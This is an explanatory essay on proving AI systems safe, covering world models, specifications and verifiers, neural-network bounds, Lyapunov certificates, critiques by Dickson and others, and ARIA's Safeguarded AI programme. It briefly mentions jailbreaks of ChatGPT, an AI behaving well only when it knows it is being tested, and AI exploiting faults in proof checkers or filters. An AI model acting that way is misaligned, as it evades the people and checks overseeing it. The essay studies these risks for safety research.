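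In Littlewood and Wright's model, successful tests can never lower the probability that a program is *perfect*, because a perfect program always passes them. But successful tests can lower confidence in a weaker claim, such as a failure rate below one in 1,000, if a long run without failures makes the assessor suspect the test oracle. An assessor who doubts such a result can check the specification and the oracle directly, for example by giving the oracle wrong answers to see whether it rejects them.

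## Proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that nothing else could guarantee control over an AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for such proofs. They think testing is not enough. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

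### A world model, a specification and a verifier

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a DNA synthesiser, can illustrate the framework's three parts. The machine assembles DNA to order, and a terrorist might use it to make a virus. The *world model* describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings. Here it could describe how the instructions sent to the machine determine the DNA it produces. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It could require that the DNA never contain a sequence from a list of known pathogens. The *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, and the machine will not start without a valid proof.

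Such a proof would cover every possible order, including one an AI designed to get past an ordinary filter. It would not protect against a dangerous virus missing from the list. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose something much broader, an AI for biochemical design that releases a design only with a proof that the design is safe for humans. Its world model would have to include human biology, and its specification would have to define harm.

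The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. When nobody knows the exact details of the surroundings, the world model should cautiously allow for everything that might happen.

In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998, a program comes with a proof that it follows certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want graphics chips, drones and laboratory machines to check programs this way, so that people would not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. They write that even the most powerful AI can't "fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". This is true if the checker is sound, but AI models have since become very good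 at finding faults in real checkers.

### Proofs about software

A specification is easiest to write when it covers only what a program does. The theorem about lean-zip, for example, is only about the data before and after compression. AI agents wrote both that program and its proof, and another AI system has added proofs to two cryptographic libraries already in use. These are among the most advanced verified results of 2026.

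Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In 2025, researchers gave general-purpose AI models more than 12,000 specifications and asked for verified programs. The models' success rates in three proof languages were 27%, 44% and 82%.

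Proofs of this kind can make it much harder for an attacker, human or AI, to take over a computer. But a program that nobody can break into can still do damage elsewhere. In an online debate about the proposals, one participant imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might reach. This is difficult even though all of those systems are software, which people can in principle describe exactly.

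### Bounds on a neural network's output

Chatbots and most other modern AI systems are *neural networks*, large numerical functions that developers train on examples instead of writing line by line. People can still prove things about them. Suppose a tiny network reads a sensor value x between 0 and 2 and sets the speed of a pump, which must never exceed 1.5:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
speed = a − b
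```

*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. As x goes from 0 to 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The speed must therefore lie between −1 and 2, which is not good enough. The true maximum is 1, but the method misses this because it treats a and b as unrelated, when in fact they rise together. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges helps:

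```
x from 0 to 1:     a from 0 to 1,     b = 0,             speed from 0 to 1
x from 1 to 1.5:   a from 1 to 1.5,   b from 0 to 0.5,   speed from 0.5 to 1.5
x from 1.5 to 2:   a from 1.5 to 2,   b from 0.5 to 1,   speed from 0.5 to 1.5
```

This proves that the speed never exceeds 1.5 for any reading between 0 and 2, including readings that nobody tested. It does not show that the sensor works or that 1.5 is a safe speed.

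The work grows quickly with the size of the network. If a network has 100 inputs, cutting each input's range in half produces about 10³⁰ combinations, so practical tools have to choose carefully where to split. Omohundro expects advanced AI provers to find much better bounds, but concedes that trying to bound the behaviour of *transformers*, the networks behind chatbots, may not be fruitful.

Specifying which inputs the proof should cover can also be hard. A carmaker would like to prove that its network recognises every picture of a pedestrian, but nobody can write down a formal definition of all such pictures. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular picture will not change the network's answer, which is useful but much weaker than what the carmaker wanted.

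Tegmark and Omohundro would rather avoid verifying large networks. They expect neural networks to discover algorithms and write programs, and people to run only those programs, which are easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automatic tool analyzed it and produced Python code that did the same. His team then proved that this algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so people benefit from it by running that algorithm instead of the network.

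Nobody knows how many of a chatbot's abilities would fit into a program simple enough to verify. The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified tools. But in another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that these tools could not compete with generally capable AI and do not replace other work on safety.

It may be possible to prove that a neural network controls a machine safely without first turning the network into a program. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, doubts that anyone could directly prove that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She suggests looking for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If friction keeps reducing the energy,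 the ball can never climb higher than it started. Similarly, if a controller always reduces the quantity, the machine can never reach a dangerous state where the quantity is higher than it was at the start. An AI system can search for the function, and a small trusted program can check it.

Ammann cites recent research, including a 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining the Lyapunov functions of a system's parts. She also describes pairing a complicated controller with a monitor and a backup controller, then proving that the combination is safe. This resembles Littlewood and Rushby's two channels, since the simple backup is the part people are most likely to get perfect.

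### Whether anyone can model the world

The hardest claims to prove are about harm to people. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has a good enough model of the world to prove them. He points out that such a proof would be extremely valuable for today's drones and self-driving cars, and thinks someone would already have produced one if it were practical.

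Dickson's example of what verification can do is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

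In a reply below the post, Omohundro agreed that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult. But he expects AI to create much more dangerous attackers and to make proofs much easier to produce, so past practice may be a poor guide.

Omohundro also disputes Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete rules. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, though not extremes such as black holes. But even if people know every law that governs the atoms in a virus, they may be unable to calculate what the virus will do to a person. Dickson notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a harmful virus might take years to show its effects.

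Omohundro's best reply is that a proof does not have to simulate anything. A weight on a spring shows how this works. If x is the distance from its resting position, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, then, without friction, its total energy E never changes:

```
E = ½mv² + ½kx²
so  ½kx² ≤ E
and |x| ≤ √(2E/k)  at all times
```

Nobody has to follow the weight's movements to know that it will never go past this limit. Dickson wrote that guarantees about the physical world would at best hold for "rough approximations" over short periods, but this guarantee holds for as long as the spring obeys the equation. But it is hard to see what similar quantity could separate harmless DNA from harmful DNA.

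Proving something narrower may be enough. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the DNA proposal and ignored the option of a machine that cannot make *certain* pathogens. The objection is fair, because checking DNA against a list of sequences doesn't require simulating the human body. But the narrower proof protects people from less, because it covers only the sequences that experts decide to list.

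Other kinds of harm don't have such an obvious substitute. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. The reader might post the answer online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model should include. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

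A good model also needs data. Google's researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues' cautious world models partly address this, because they can allow for every state that fits the available measurements. But as with interval arithmetic, a model that allows for too much will include disasters that could never happen, and nobody will be able to prove that even a harmless system is safe.

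### Attackers and the layers beneath a model

Omohundro argues that engineers already work with precise models arranged in layers. Chip designers, for example, treat a circuit as a pattern of zeros and ones, and other specialists make sure the physical chip behaves that way. The rules at each level rest on experiments and on the level below.

These rules assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Omohundro himself gives the example of an attacker who secretly changes how a factory makes steel beams, so that the figures in an engineer's handbook no longer apply. Row-hammer attacks do something similar to memory chips. He concludes that the proofs must also model the ways an attacker could reach a lower layer, which makes the model larger where people know least. Another participant in the debate said that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could make it do so while following every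 current engineering rule.

Dickson also asks how a user would know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. A synthesiser could contain a hidden change to its circuits, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running at the other end. He thinks proofs would need constant physical inspections to back them up. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks digital signatures, but someone would then have to show that this hardware is secure. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open questions, writing that people need good reason to believe a proof concerns "the system in question, and not some other system".

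The dispute about AI's help is partly resolved. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so that forecast was too cautious. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it surpassed human experts, and a proof of a theorem about numbers is little evidence on that question.

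### How much confidence a safety proof can add

The odds formula shows why the specification's content matters so much. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone looks for a proof, and that a safe system always gets one. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how often an unsafe system gets a proof, which can happen when its specification or world model leaves out the danger. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

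| Claim | What the specification must mention | Chance that an unsafe system gets a proof | Odds of safety after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software component behaves correctly | The program's inputs and outputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| A network's output keeps a machine within safe limits | The range of inputs, the limits and the machine | 1 in 50 | 50 to 1 |
| An AI system does not harm people | People, their surroundings and what counts as harm | 1 in 3 | 3 to 1 |

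A perfect checker would not improve the last row. We could be equally certain of the formal theorem in all three cases, but in each successive case it gives us less information about the claim people care about.

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a proof that an AI is "friendly" would give people more confidence in its safety than they could otherwise have. MIRI accepted that nobody could be completely sure that the formal definition of "friendly" captures everything people value, or that the proof has no errors. It expected this definition to be harder to write than a definition of security because it involves a lot of philosophy.

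One reason was that a future AI might rewrite itself many times. If each of 10,000 rewrites had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. MIRI quotes its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that errors would not build up this way if the AI proved each rewrite correct, since a long proof in a consistent system is as reliable as a short one. But if the definition of friendliness is wrong, every rewrite will preserve the mistake.

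MIRI summed up its view by saying that a friendly AI "might work" with a proof and definitely would not work without one. Its essay doesn't establish that a proof is necessary, and plenty of software works without one. Omohundro argues for something similar. He writes that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. If so, a system that could not be proved safe would be unsafe.

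But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in *every* possible interpretation of the axioms, and a statement can be true of the actual system without meeting this condition. For example, suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the ZFC axioms of set theory and opens a dangerous valve if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the valve will stay shut forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. This matters little in practice, since engineers can avoid such designs. Omohundro makes the same point in response to the objection that no method can verify every program. He argues that developers need to verify only the systems they choose to build, and they can choose ones that are easy to verify.

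A participant in another online discussion worried that people would prove a design safe and only later find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety. Cryptographers still make both kinds of mistake after decades of practice. Someone asked whether proofs about algorithms fail less often and was told that they probably do, because people can test an algorithm before trying to prove it correct, and because correctness is easier to define than security. AI safety has neither advantage. Proof assistants have since made mistakes in the proof much less likely, but they have not done the same for mistakes in the definition.

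A mistaken proof could do more harm than no proof if it makes people careless. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so its owners isolate it, and the isolation has a 1% chance of failing to contain a dangerous system. The chance of a disaster is 0.1%. Now suppose a proof cuts the chance that the system is dangerous to 1%, and the owners respond by removing the isolation. The chance of a disaster rises tenfold, to 1%, even though the system is less likely to be dangerous.

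It is sensible to keep the other precautions even with a proof. Ammann proposes monitoring systems while they run, to check whether events match the world model behind the proof. If they don't, the operators would know that the guarantee may no longer apply.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, was the largest government test of these ideas described in the sources on this debate. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework, was its first director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would release a system for use in fields such as energy or medicine only with mathematical guarantees of safety. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way.

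*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received money in April 2025 to work on applications. One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed.

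That part never went ahead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said each new AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities he had wanted to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA spent the £18 million on tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs instead.

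ARIA also changed the programme's applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot, but by the time it changed course, companies had already made high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

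ARIA's change of direction is not evidence that proving an AI system harmless is impossible, because ARIA did not report that anyone had tried and failed. The goal stated in the May 2026 thesis is still to write specifications that limit how much an AI system can raise the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. But for now, most of the new money for applications is going to work on claims about software and hardware, where specifications are easiest to write. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann promised in the call for proposals that an independent team would attack the results of every eight-week stage, which would show how well the proven claims hold outside the models used in the proofs.
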